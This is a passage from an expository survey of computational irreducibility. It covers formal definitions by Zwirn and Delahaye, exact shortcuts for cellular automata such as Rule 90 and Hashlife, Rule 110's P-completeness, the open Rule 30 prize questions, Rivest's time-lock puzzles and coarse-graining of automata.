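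The reading that fits Wolfram's words about steps is that a process is irreducible if no algorithm can reach its outcome in a number of steps that grows at a lower order than the process itself. Wolfram reasoned this way in 1985 about the state of a single cell at step t. Stating the question takes about log t digits, and for a simple automaton, finding the answer takes about as long as reading the question. For a universal automaton, he expected the answer to take order t steps, which is exponentially longer. By this generous standard, a method that cut the work from t² to t would hardly count as a shortcut.

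Zwirn and Delahaye do count such savings. For an elementary automaton started from one live cell, they compare the time needed to list the first n rows with the time needed to find row n alone.

| Elementary rules | Listing the first n rows | Finding row n alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | O(n) | O(1), a fixed amount of work |
| 2, 6 | O(n) | O(n) |
| 90, 158 | O(n²) | O(n) |
| 30, 110 | O(n²) | Unknown, but at most O(n²) |

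Rule 158's rows alternate between two repeating strings that anyone can write down directly, although its pattern looks fairly complicated. Rules 2 and 6 produce only a sloping line, so Zwirn and Delahaye do not want to call them irreducible, even though finding row n alone takes no less work than computing every row up to it. That leaves automata like Rules 30 and 110 as candidates for irreducibility.

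### The definition of Zwirn and Delahaye

Zwirn and Delahaye do not think running time is enough to define irreducibility. An algorithm might take as long as the simulation but get to row n by an entirely different route. They want a definition that captures Wolfram's idea that one has to go through the earlier states.

Requiring a program to pass through exactly the same states as the automaton would be too strict. A program could store every row in mirror image and flip only the last one. It would never produce the automaton's intermediate rows, but it would not be a shortcut. The definition therefore has to specify how closely a program's intermediate states must match the automaton's.

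Zwirn and Delahaye do this for any function f that assigns a whole number f(n) to each whole number n. (A row of cells counts as a number written in binary.) The definition has three parts:

- An *E-Turing machine*, or enumerating machine, for f is a single Turing machine that computes f(n) for any given n and writes f(1), f(2), …, f(n − 1) in order along the way. It is *efficient* if no other enumerating machine for f is faster by more than a constant factor when n is large. Let E(n) be the time an efficient one takes.
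- An *approximation* of an enumerating machine writes data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order instead. There must be a single helper machine P that turns each rᵢ into f(i) within F(i) steps, where F(n) becomes negligible compared with E(n)/n as n grows. E(n)/n is the average time the efficient machine spends on each value.
- The function f is *computationally irreducible* if and only if every Turing machine that computes f is an approximation of an enumerating machine for f.

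Tabatabaei Ghomi describes the definition as two conditions, that the process has the best possible running time and that every other process computing the same result passes through close approximations of its intermediate states. Only the second is part of the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye derive the first from it, proving that if f is irreducible, no machine that computes f is faster than an efficient enumerating machine by more than a constant factor.

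The proof starts with any machine M that computes f. Since f is irreducible, M writes r₁, r₂ and so on as it runs. A combined machine can run M, pausing it each time one of these appears to compute the corresponding value of f with P and write that value down. The combined machine lists all the values of f, so it is an enumerating machine and cannot be faster than E(n) by more than a constant factor. The pauses add negligible time, so M cannot be faster than E(n) by more than a constant factor either.

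### Zwirn's revision

Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, changed the definition after a colleague, Serge Grigorieff, gave him a counterexample. The new version uses the running time B(n) of the fastest machine of any kind that computes f. It therefore applies only to functions that have a fastest machine, up to a constant factor. Manuel Blum proved that some functions have none, because for every program there is another that is much faster. Zwirn regards these as artificial and sets them aside. The revised definition runs as follows:

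- A machine M is an approximation of an enumerating machine for f if there are a helper machine P and a time limit F(n) = O(B(n)/n) that meet the following condition. For every n, M writes results r(n,1), r(n,2), …, r(n,n) in order, and P can compute f(i) from n, i and r(n,i) within F(i) steps.
- A computation of f(n) is *based on* M if it consists of running M until r(n,n) is complete and then using P to turn this into f(n).
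- The function f is *strongly irreducible* if, for every Turing machine that computes f, there is an approximation M such that the machine's computation of f(n) is based on M for every n. It is *irreducible* if, for every such machine, this holds for infinitely many n.

A row of Rule 30 has up to 2n + 1 cells, and listing n rows takes order n² steps, an average of order n per row. The 2011 definition allowed P less than this, which is too little time even to write out a row. The revised time limit allows order n if no faster method exists for the automaton. P also receives n and i, and the intermediate results may now differ from one n to another.

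The weaker notion of irreducibility also covers functions with some easy values. Suppose f is strongly irreducible, and define g by g(2i − 1) = f(i) and g(2i) = 1. Then g is not strongly irreducible, because its values at even arguments are trivial to find, but its values at odd arguments are as hard to compute as those of f. Zwirn proves that B(n) and E(n) are of the same order for strongly irreducible functions, so the fastest method is at most a constant factor faster than listing all the values. If a function is merely irreducible, then for each machine that computes it, there are infinitely many n at which the machine is at most a constant factor faster than listing.

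Zwirn also considers whether irreducibility depends on notation, since researchers had made a game with simple, predictable rules look irreducible by describing it differently. He calls two functions *computationally analogous* if each can be computed quickly from the other, within the time allowed to P. He proves that two such functions have the same order of computation time, and that if one is irreducible, so is the other. A change of notation can therefore affect whether a function counts as irreducible only if the translation itself requires a good deal of computation.

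The phrase "every Turing machine" is still a problem because it includes very wasteful machines. A program could find a cell in row n of Rule 110 by working out the three cells above it, then the three above each of those, and so on back to the start, discarding each result once it has been used. This takes roughly 3ⁿ operations, but the program never has a complete earlier row in memory. It apparently does not pass through approximations of the earlier rows, so Rule 110 would fail the definition even if it had no shortcut. Krumm and Müller paraphrase the definition as covering only efficient machines, which would solve the problem. The theorem about running time would still hold, since it is enough for the fastest machine to pass through the intermediate values.

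### No proven example

Nobody has shown that any particular function meets the definition. Zwirn wrote in 2023 that a rigorous proof was out of reach even for the best candidates, and that the existence of computationally irreducible functions was an open problem. The theorem establishes what would follow if a function were irreducible, but it does not show that Rule 110 or anything else is irreducible.

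Some of the proposed examples of computational irreducibility have also failed. Zwirn and Delahaye suggested 2ⁿ in decimal notation, the factorial n!, the nth prime, and Rules 30 and 110, among others. Their own theorem rules out the powers of 2. The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, and repeated squaring with fast multiplication produces it in time that grows only a little faster than the number of digits. An enumerating machine also has to write out all the smaller powers, about 150,000 digits in total. The factorial fails for the same reason, and the primes fail because mathematicians can count the primes below a limit without listing them. Zwirn remarked in 2013 that a machine can compute a power of 3 without going through all the smaller ones.

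Another of Zwirn's candidates is Langton's ant, which moves on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. For about 10,000 steps the ant seems to wander at random. Then it starts to build a straight road, repeating the same 104 steps for ever. Zwirn notes that nobody could have predicted the road from the rule. But once somebody has seen the ant start the road, and the rest of the grid is white, they can work out where the ant will be after a trillion steps. So a claim that the ant is irreducible has to be about many different starting grids.

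Rules 30 and 110 remain plausible candidates for computational irreducibility, as does a function that counts how many of the first n starting patterns in the Game of Life still have live cells after n steps. The evidence for all of them is that nobody has found a shortcut.

### Constant factors and faster computers

This definition has to ignore constant factors, as O notation does, because if "as many steps" meant exactly as many, no process would be irreducible. By a standard theorem that Zwirn and Delahaye cite, any Turing machine can be replaced by one that takes a thousandth as many steps, plus the time to read the input. The new machine uses a larger alphabet and does many of the old steps in one. Automata can be sped up in a similar way. For any elementary rule, one can make a table of all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 blocks of 15 cells and record what the middle five cells will be five steps later.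 Each lookup then advances five cells by five steps, replacing 25 updates.

A constant-factor speedup can be enough for prediction. Zwirn and Delahaye acknowledge that a modern computer runs the same program faster than an older one, but they set this aside because they are interested in algorithms. For someone who wants a forecast, that difference in speed may be all that matters. Suppose a long row of lamps follows Rule 110, with every lamp updating once a second. A computer that updates a billion cells a second can find the state after a full day, 86,400 steps, in about seven and a half seconds. For n steps, the computer needs n² updates and the lamps need n seconds, so the lamps eventually catch up, but only after a billion steps, or nearly 32 years. A computer that also updated all its cells at once, only faster, would always stay ahead.

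Weather services depend on this kind of advantage. Their computers calculate how the atmosphere will change over one short interval after another, and finish tomorrow's forecast well before tomorrow. Their models also leave out most of the detail in the air, which reduces the computation further. The forecast is both a simulation and a prediction. Computational irreducibility implies that forecasters must step through the intervals, but it does not prevent them from doing so faster than the weather unfolds.

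Constant factors can make an algorithm need more operations at first than one whose operation count grows faster. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes a wasteful version of the doubling program that needs more operations than program A up to the tenth generation, although A's operation count grows exponentially. With 150 pointless operations per generation, for example, the wasteful program would need about 1,500 operations for ten generations, against 1,023 for A. He concludes that irreducibility in Zwirn's sense guarantees unpredictability only as time goes to infinity. This is correct, and it applies to any definition based on orders of growth. Such a definition describes how the computation needed for a forecast grows as we look further ahead, but not whether a forecast for a given date will be ready in time.

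### Predictors that contain a copy

Krumm and Müller, who are interested in free will, propose a stricter idea that does not depend on speed. In Wolfram Science, Wolfram suspects that the computation behind human thought is often irreducible, which would explain why people's behaviour seems free of obvious laws. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that this explains at most why we seem to be free, and leaves open whether we are.

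Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John who on some mornings thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan his flat in the evening and feed the data to a computer in a locked safe, which calculates what he will have for breakfast. Whether the computer finishes before dawn or a week later, it shows that the breakfast followed from the state of the flat the night before. Krumm and Müller argue that the speed of the prediction is therefore irrelevant to John's freedom. They ask instead whether the computer had to represent John's thoughts of his wife to get the right answer. If it did, the safe contained another copy of the relevant parts of John, and he can still regard himself as the source of his decision.

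A process has *computational sourcehood* if attempts to reproduce its output can typically succeed only by an almost exact, step-by-step simulation that contains everything functionally relevant in the process. Irreducibility rules out only faster ways to get the output, whereas sourcehood would also rule out slower ways that work by unrelated means, because it requires the predictor to preserve the structure of the original process.

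Krumm and Müller conjecture that sourcehood is common, meaning that a universal Turing machine reproduces the output of most other machines by some form of step-by-step simulation. This is true of the universal machines in standard textbooks, but Krumm and Müller could not settle the general case. The conjecture is also hard to state because "most" has to allow for exceptions, such as a machine with an obvious inefficiency that the universal machine can skip, and the exceptions may differ from one universal machine to another.

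The wasteful program for Rule 110 suggests a further difficulty, because a universal machine could be designed the same way. It would recompute each symbol on the other machine's tape whenever it needed that symbol, then discard it. It would reproduce every output without ever storing the whole tape at once. Every symbol would appear at some point, many of them repeatedly, but scattered through the computation. Whether that counts as a copy depends on what "some form of" simulation includes. If it includes this, the conjecture is easier to believe but implies less about how closely the simulation resembles John.

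### Azadi's model of agency

Azadi (2025) argues in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that genuinely autonomous agents are unpredictable from outside. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its internal states depend on more than its immediate inputs, its own internal logic contributes to its actions, and it can read from and write to its environment. Azadi then argues that such an agent must be universal, that some questions about its future are therefore undecidable, and that it can perform irreducible computations.

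The argument for universality also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. One of those goals is to imitate a universal Turing machine, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Without it, the three conditions would not be enough. A thermostat that remembers how long the heating has been on, and switches it off after an hour whatever the temperature, seems to meet all three. It has a memory, its actions depend partly on that memory, and it measures and changes the room's temperature. But it has only a few internal states and is easy to predict. Azadi's proof assigns a separate internal state to each state of the universal machine and lets the agent's internal logic follow the machine's table of instructions. The three conditions do not guarantee that an agent has enough states or that its logic can follow any given table. The proof also uses the environment as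 an unlimited tape.

A more basic problem with Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility is that no process that runs for long enough can meet it. The definition requires the length of the shortest program that produces a process's output from its input to be at least about as large as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program already produces that output and has a fixed length, so the shortest program can be no longer than that, however many steps the process takes. Zwirn and Delahaye had already rejected definitions based on the complexity of the output, because a function whose only values are 0 and 1 never has a complex output, even if it takes a lot of work to compute.

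Azadi also adopts computational sourcehood, but as part of a definition. An agent has it if every accurate predictor preserves the causal structure of the agent's computation and some conditions drawn from biology also hold. The definition names the property that Krumm and Müller hoped to find in most machines, but it does not show that any agent has it.

In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech (2026) says that Azadi derives conditions for autonomous behaviour from undecidability, irreducibility and the coupling between an agent and its environment. But Azadi's theorems mostly start from autonomy and derive universality, then irreducibility. Even if every step held, they would show only that autonomous agents are capable of irreducible computation. They would not show that irreducible computation makes something an agent, and Rule 110 is a likely counterexample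 because it is universal and may well be irreducible but has no goals.

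## What has been proved about exact shortcuts

Nobody has proved that Rule 110 or any other process meets Zwirn's definition, but there are many theorems about shortcuts. Some give an exact shortcut for a particular automaton, while others show that no shortcut of a certain size works for every starting state.

### Rule 90 and its relatives

The row of hats follows Rule 90. We can count the hats from the binary digits of the step number and find their positions by comparing digits.

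Rule 90 makes a cell black (state 1) if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Suppose only the cell at position 0 starts black. After t steps, its influence has spread along every route of t moves, each one place to the left or right. Influences that reach the same cell cancel in pairs, so a cell is black exactly when an odd number of routes lead to it. A route with k moves to the right and t − k to the left ends at position 2k − t. The number of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose which k of the t moves go right. So the cell at position 2k − t is black after t steps if and only if C(t, k) is odd.

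Finding whether C(t, k) is odd or even does not require computing it. By a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas, C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary. C(5, 1) = 5 is odd because 1 is 001, and 101 also has a 1 in the last place. C(5, 2) = 10 is even because 2 is 010, and 101 has a 0 in the middle place.

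For example, when t = 1,048,577, or 2²⁰ + 1, its binary form has a 1 at each end and nineteen 0s between them. Only four values of k have 1s only where t does: 0, 1, 2²⁰ and 2²⁰ + 1. After t steps, therefore, exactly four cells are black, at positions −1,048,577, −1,048,575, 1,048,575 and 1,048,577. A simulation would need about 1.1 trillion updates to find them.

Every other starting row has a shortcut too. When t is a power of two, the only values of k that fit inside it are 0 and t. A cell's state after 2ʲ steps therefore depends on just two starting cells, the ones 2ʲ places to its left and right, and the cell is black if exactly one of them was. One million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven of these jumps replace a million steps. Wolfram put Rule 90 in class 3 because it looks disorderly from a random start, but it still has this shortcut, so a pattern can look complicated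 without being irreducible.

These methods work because Rule 90 is *additive*, meaning that we can follow each black cell separately and combine the results by cancelling in pairs. Rule 150, which makes a cell black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black, is additive as well. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, gives a formula for the column next to its centre. Counting the starting row as the first, the nth cell down is black exactly when n ends in an odd number of 0s in binary. Rule 30 is very close to Rule 150. If p, q and r are the three cells above, its new state is

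p + q + r + qr (mod 2)

and without the product qr this would be Rule 150. The product stops the influences of separate cells from simply adding up.

Even Rule 30 has shortcuts in places. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, studies the diagonals that run parallel to the edges of its pattern when it starts from one black cell. The state at step n of the eighth diagonal from the right edge is

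C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16) (mod 2)

which Lucas's theorem reduces to three comparisons of binary digits. This diagonal repeats every 32 steps. But the centre cell at step n lies on diagonal n + 1, so each step down the centre column needs a new formula. Nersissian proves that the periods of the diagonals grow without limit, and points out that a short formula may still take a lot of work to find.

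### Hashlife

In 1984 the programmer Bill Gosper published an algorithm for the Game of Life, now known as Hashlife, that finds shortcuts without anyone needing to understand the pattern. It relies on the fact that influence in Life travels at most one cell per step, so a square block of cells determines what its central part will be a little later, whatever surrounds the block. A 4 × 4 block determines its central 2 × 2 block one step later, and a block 1,024 cells wide determines its central 512 × 512 block 256 steps later.

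Hashlife stores each distinct block once in a table, together with its future centre. To find the future centre of a large block, it covers the block with nine overlapping squares half as wide and looks up the future centre of each. It then joins these centres into four squares and looks up their future centres in turn. Each round of lookups advances the pattern by a number of time steps equal to an eighth of the large block's width in cells, so the two rounds advance it by a quarter of the width. If a smaller block is not in the table yet, the algorithm computes its future centre the same way from still smaller blocks.

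Doubling the block's width also doubles the number of steps in a jump. If a pattern consists mostly of repeated parts, like a glider gun and its stream, each doubling adds only a few new blocks to the table. Forty doublings multiply the length of a jump by about a trillion. The result is exact because the algorithm reuses only blocks that match cell for cell.

Hashlife does badly when blocks seldom recur. There are 2⁶⁴ possible 8 × 8 blocks, about 18 billion billion, so no table could hold them all. In a disorderly pattern, most of the larger blocks are new, and the algorithm fills its memory with results it never uses again. It can then be slower than an ordinary simulation. The R pentomino repeats little while it is still producing debris, but once it has settled down, Hashlife can move its gliders through empty space a huge number of generations at a time.

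Tables save some work even on disorderly patterns. The table of 15-cell blocks described earlier replaces 25 updates of an elementary automaton with one lookup. If the blocks grow with the number of steps n, to about log₂ n cells, the table has about n entries and each lookup replaces about (log₂ n)²/9 updates. That is about 44 updates for a million steps, and the number grows slowly with n. Every elementary automaton, including Rule 30, therefore has a shortcut slightly better than a constant factor on a machine that can look up any entry in one operation.

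### What undecidability leaves open

Someone can know how to skip many steps of a process without knowing whether it ever ends. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest time a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it halts. Researchers still have not been able to classify some machines with six states and two symbols as halting or running for ever. According to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge used a system built on the language model Gemini to find rules for 11 of these machines. Each rule describes many steps at once, and the researchers checked the proofs with the program Lean 4. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines halts.

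The rules resemble the one in the Collatz problem, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Such a rule is quick to apply, but it can be very hard to prove where applying it repeatedly leads.

Undecidability concerns the second kind of difficulty. By the halting theorem, no single method can correctly determine, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. For any one machine, either a program that just prints "it halts" or one that just prints "it never halts" gives the right answer, even if we don't know which. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable.

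A particular set of axioms can still fail to settle whether a single machine halts. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for every formal system, there is some machine that never halts but cannot be proved within the system to run for ever. Suppose that a system proved only truths about machines, and had a proof for every machine that runs for ever. One could then run any machine while searching through all possible proofs, until either the machine halted or a proof that it never halts turned up. This would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

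Undecidability limits what can be proved about a machine, but it does not prevent anyone from running it. Redden (2025) makes this point in *Provability vs. Execution* against a group of physicists who had argued from undecidability that nobody could simulate the universe.

Undecidability does limit how well we can predict running times, but only across whole families of machines. For any computable formula that sets a time limit based on a machine's number of states, some machine runs past its limit and then halts. Otherwise, we could solve the halting problem by running each machine up to its limit, because any machine still running then would never halt.

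### The time hierarchy theorem

Computer scientists prove limits on finite computations by capping the number of steps in Turing's argument. One such proof uses a program D that reads the text of another program, n symbols long, and runs that program with this text as its input for at most n² steps. If the program finishes within that limit and answers yes, D answers no. Otherwise, D answers yes.

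Now suppose that some program E always gives the same answers as D and takes at most n² steps. When D reads the text of E, it has time to run E to the end and then gives the opposite answer. E therefore disagrees with D about its own text, so there is no such program. D itself takes somewhat more than n² steps, because it has to interpret the other program and keep count. (To cover programs that take a fixed multiple of n² steps, one adds meaningless text to them, which makes n larger until D's extra time is enough.)

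The *time hierarchy theorem*, in the version that Zwirn and Delahaye give, states that some problems can be solved in O(n² log² n) steps but not in O(n²). The same argument works for other time limits, so some problems have exponential-time solutions but no polynomial-time ones. This result requires no unproved assumption, unlike the claim that PSPACE-complete problems are hard.

The problem D solves is artificial because it involves running arbitrary programs under a time bound. Proving a similar limit for a cellular automaton requires showing that the automaton can also run arbitrary programs without taking too long.

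### Rule 110

Cook showed that Rule 110 can run arbitrary programs. He used a simple kind of computer called a *cyclic tag system*, which consists of a string of 0s and 1s and a list of strings to add to it. At each step, the system removes the first symbol of the string and adds the current item on the list to the end only if that symbol was a 1. Either way, it then moves to the next item, returning to the top of the list after the last.

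For example, let the list be 01, 1 and let the starting string be 11. The first step removes a 1 and adds 01, which gives 101. The second removes a 1 and adds 1, which gives 011. The third removes a 0 and adds nothing, which gives 11. The fourth removes a 1 and adds 1, which gives 11 again. The first item on the list is now next, as it was at the start, so the system repeats these four steps forever. With longer lists, a cyclic tag system can imitate any Turing machine.

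Rule 110 produces localized structures that move across a regular background, as gliders do in Life. Cook arranged them so that some groups represent the string and others bring in the items on the list. When the groups collide, the surviving structures represent the string after the next step. The starting row needs a repeating supply of structures on both sides, so it is not a finite pattern on white cells.

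Universality alone does not show that Rule 110 is hard to predict over a finite time. If the automaton needed 2ᵗ steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, a method that predicted the result in time polynomial in t would be exponentially faster than running the automaton. The known simulations had an exponential slowdown until Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that Rule 110 can simulate Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown.

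They concluded that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a problem in P is P-complete if an NC computation can translate every problem in P into it. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors working together can solve in a number of rounds that grows no faster than some power of log n, where n is the size of the input. Wolfram Science puts additive automata such as Rule 90 in NC.

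An NC method for Rule 110 would therefore put all of P in NC. For a million steps, (log₂ t)² is about 400, so such a method might replace a million rounds with a few hundred. Most computer scientists think P is larger than NC, in which case no such method exists. The result does not exclude smaller speedups, because a method that took √t rounds, or that cut the total number of operations from t² to t^1.5, would not imply P = NC.

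We can drop the assumption about P and NC if we write t in binary and measure the work against the length of the question. With 100 binary digits, one can ask about step 10³⁰. By the time hierarchy theorem, there is a problem that a Turing machine can solve in exponential time but not in polynomial time. Neary and Woods's result shows that Rule 110 can simulate a machine that solves this problem and produce the answer after at most exponentially many steps t, so t has only polynomially many digits. A method for predicting Rule 110 in time polynomial in the length of the starting row's description and the number of digits of t would therefore solve the original problem in polynomial time, which is impossible.

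So Rule 110 has no general shortcut of the kind that Rule 90 has. Because the slowdown is polynomial, the work in the hardest cases must also grow at least as fast as some fixed power of t. That power may be well below 2, so this does not show that simulation is the best method, or that Rule 110 is irreducible in Zwirn's sense.

These results all concern the worst case. They show that every method fails or takes a long time on some starting rows, and the rows used in the proofs contain carefully encoded programs. They do not establish how hard it is to predict Rule 110 from a random row or from a single black cell.

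A problem that is hard in the worst case can be much easier in the cases a cipher uses. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a cipher on the knapsack problem, the task of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. In its general form, this problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Adi Shamir could break the basic version of the cipher a few years later because the lists it used were much easier than the worst ones.

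### The Rule 30 prizes

Theorems about the worst case are no help with Rule 30 from a single black cell, and nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal. Wolfram notes that it has no obvious modular structures from which to build a computer. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for the answers to three questions about its centre column:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white cells each occur half the time in the long run?
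3. Does computing the nth cell take at least order n operations?

People have computed the first billion cells without finding a period. Of those cells, 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 are white, a difference of 50,076. For a billion tosses of a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of about 31,600, so a gap of this size would not be unusual.

Computing a billion cells of a column without finding a pattern does not prove that none will appear later. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks quite random for about 250 steps, then takes a fixed value and keeps it for at least a million more.

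The third question comes closest to irreducibility. Direct simulation takes order n² updates, so even a yes would still allow a large shortcut, from n² to n. Wolfram thinks the answer is yes, though he says such lower bounds are always very hard to prove. Most known lower bounds are little more than the time needed to read the input, which here is about log n.

He compares the column to the digits of π, where a method can skip the intermediate results without saving much work. Until the 1990s people assumed that finding the nth digit meant computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to compute the nth digit without them, but his method still takes at least order n operations because it uses numbers n digits long.

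Most of the progress has been on the first question. Rule 30 can be run sideways, because a cell's state, its right neighbour's state and the cell's next state determine the state of its left neighbour. In 1986 Erica Jen used this property to prove that no two columns can both become periodic. The argument for two adjacent columns is short. If both repeated from some step on, every column to their left would repeat from that step too, with the same period. A column far enough to the left would still be white more than a full period after that step, because the pattern would not have reached it yet. It would therefore have to stay white forever, but the edge of the pattern eventually turns it black.

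Condrey (2026) proves in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column ever settles on a single colour if the starting row has a finite number of black cells and at least one.

No column can become permanently white. Running the rule sideways from such a column would determine the cells to its left. If there were any black cell to the right, the left half would contain black cells at every odd distance beyond a certain point, which is impossible because a pattern that starts with finitely many black cells never has infinitely many. If there were no black cells to the right, there would be none to the left, and the row would be empty, but the pattern always grows at its edges. A column cannot become permanently black either, because the rule would then force the column to its left to stay white.

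Condrey says the black case already follows from a condition Jen published in 1986. For the white case, Condrey gives a short argument by hand and has checked only part of it by computer. Together, the two cases rule out a period of one, but they don't rule out a column that eventually alternates between black and white, or one with any longer period.

The first question was therefore still open in September 2026, and *OpenFrontiers* (2026) listed it among open research problems in October. In September, Nersissian noted that the theorems about fixed diagonals do not determine how the centre column eventually behaves. These dates matter because Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported in November that mathematicians had used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

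### Time-lock puzzles

Anyone could use a shortcut for Rule 30 if one were found, but some processes have a shortcut that only people who know a particular fact can use. In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used such a process to lock a message for a chosen length of time.

Their puzzle asks for the remainder when 2 raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by a number n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Let t = 10 and n = 77. One person starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time:

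4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

The answer is 16. Another person knows that 77 = 7 × 11. By a theorem of Leonhard Euler, 2⁶⁰ leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 77, where 60 = (7 − 1) × (11 − 1). She can therefore ignore multiples of 60 in the exponent. The exponent is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which equals 17 × 60 + 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

Because n is only 77 here, anyone can factor it or notice that the remainders repeat after four squarings. Rivest's real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, so neither method is practical. The person who sets the puzzle knows the primes, so they can compute the answer quickly and use it to hide the message. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square t times. Extra computers help little, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, illustrates this by asking whether two women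 can have a baby in four and a half months.

No one has proved that the squarings are unavoidable for a person who doesn't know the primes. If they are, the puzzle shows that a process can have a shortcut even though nearly everyone has to go through it step by step. For any particular n, a program with the two primes built in exists, whether or not anybody can write it. Bedau's definition excludes outcomes that have a shortcut, even one nobody has found, so the answer to the puzzle is not weakly emergent. The process is also not irreducible under definitions that consider every possible program. These definitions depend on which shortcuts exist, but a solver needs to know which ones she can find.

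The best-known puzzle of this kind is LCS35, which Rivest published in April 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take about 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Schmeh (2019) says there is no known way to do the computation faster than by successive squaring. Someone who knew the primes, however, would have needed only a few thousand squarings.

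According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot solved the puzzle in 2019, some 15 years early. His ordinary desktop processor ran for three and a half years, averaging about 700,000 squarings a second. A team led by Simon Peffers was close behind, using a new squaring algorithm on specialized hardware. It expected to finish in two months, at about 15 million squarings a second.

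Neither Fabrot nor Peffers's team found a way to avoid the squarings. Rivest said that the challenge of doing 80 trillion of them "remains unbroken", but that the time needed for each had fallen much further than he predicted. He has since issued a successor, which should take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

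## Approximate prediction of irreducible processes

A nearly correct answer to Rivest's puzzle is useless because only the exact number unlocks the message. Most forecasts can be less exact. People who ask about tomorrow's weather want to know whether it will rain, not where every air molecule will be. So a process with no exact shortcut may still be predictable in the ways people care about.

### Coarse-graining step by step

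Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that merges parts and discards detail. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for coarse descriptions of automata that follow rules of their own. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a *projection* P, which turns each block into a single new cell. At least two different blocks must become the same new cell, so that some detail disappears.
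3. Look for a new automaton B that runs on the new cells and takes one step for every N steps of the original automaton A.

The coarse description works if evolving the row and then grouping it gives the same result as grouping it and then evolving it. In symbols,

P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x

where Aᴺ(x) is the row after N steps of A, and P acts on every block of a row. If the equation holds for one step of B, it holds for all later steps, because we can apply it again to the row that results. Someone who wants only the coarse picture after a million steps can group the starting row once and then run B for a million divided by N steps.

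The condition covers infinitely many rows, but checking it takes a finite amount of work. Influence travels one cell per step, so the contents of an N-cell block N steps later depend only on the current contents of that block and its two neighbouring blocks. Testing the 2³ᴺ ways to fill those 3N cells is therefore enough.

Rule 128, for example, makes a cell black only if all three cells above it are black. With N = 2, a pair of neighbouring cells is therefore all black after two steps exactly when the pair and the pairs on either side were all black at the start. Let P make a new cell black if both cells in its pair are black, and white otherwise. Then a new cell is black after one coarse step exactly when it and its two neighbours were black before. The coarse version of Rule 128 is therefore Rule 128 itself.

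Other projections fail. If P made a new cell black whenever at least one cell in the pair was black, the rows 11 11 11 and 10 11 11 would both become three black cells. But after two steps of Rule 128, the middle pair is 11 in the first case and 00 in the second, so no rule B could turn three black cells into the correct new cell in both cases.

*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) questions how anyone can know that such predictions will hold for all starting states and any number of steps without running every case. This is a fair objection to a regularity noticed in a few runs. It doesn't apply to an exact coarse-graining, because the finite check proves the condition for every row and every later step.

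However, the saving may be modest. B has N times fewer cells than A and takes N times fewer steps, so it needs about N² times fewer updates, a reduction by only a constant factor. B can save more only if it has a shortcut that A lacks.

### What the searches found

If the new cells are black or white, there are 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 possible projections, leaving out the two that give every block the same colour. That is 14 for N = 2, 65,534 for N = 4 and about 4.3 billion for N = 5. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all of them up to N = 4. They also used a second search, which merges two block patterns, then merges any others the condition requires, and often produces automata with many colours. Together, the searches found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes.

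| Original rule | Block size | A new cell is black if | Coarse rule | What the coarse rule describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | Both cells are black | 128 | How solid black regions shrink |
| 105 | 2 | The two cells match | 150 | Where the pairs match |
| 146 | 3 | All three cells are black | 128 | How wide black regions shrink |
| 110 | 5 | The block is 01010 | 0 | The absence of one block |

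Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. A coarse version groups the cells in pairs, so each new cell has no cars, one car or two. Cells with no cars are empty road, those with one are mostly freely flowing traffic, and those with two are jams. The coarse automaton follows the jams without tracking every car's position.

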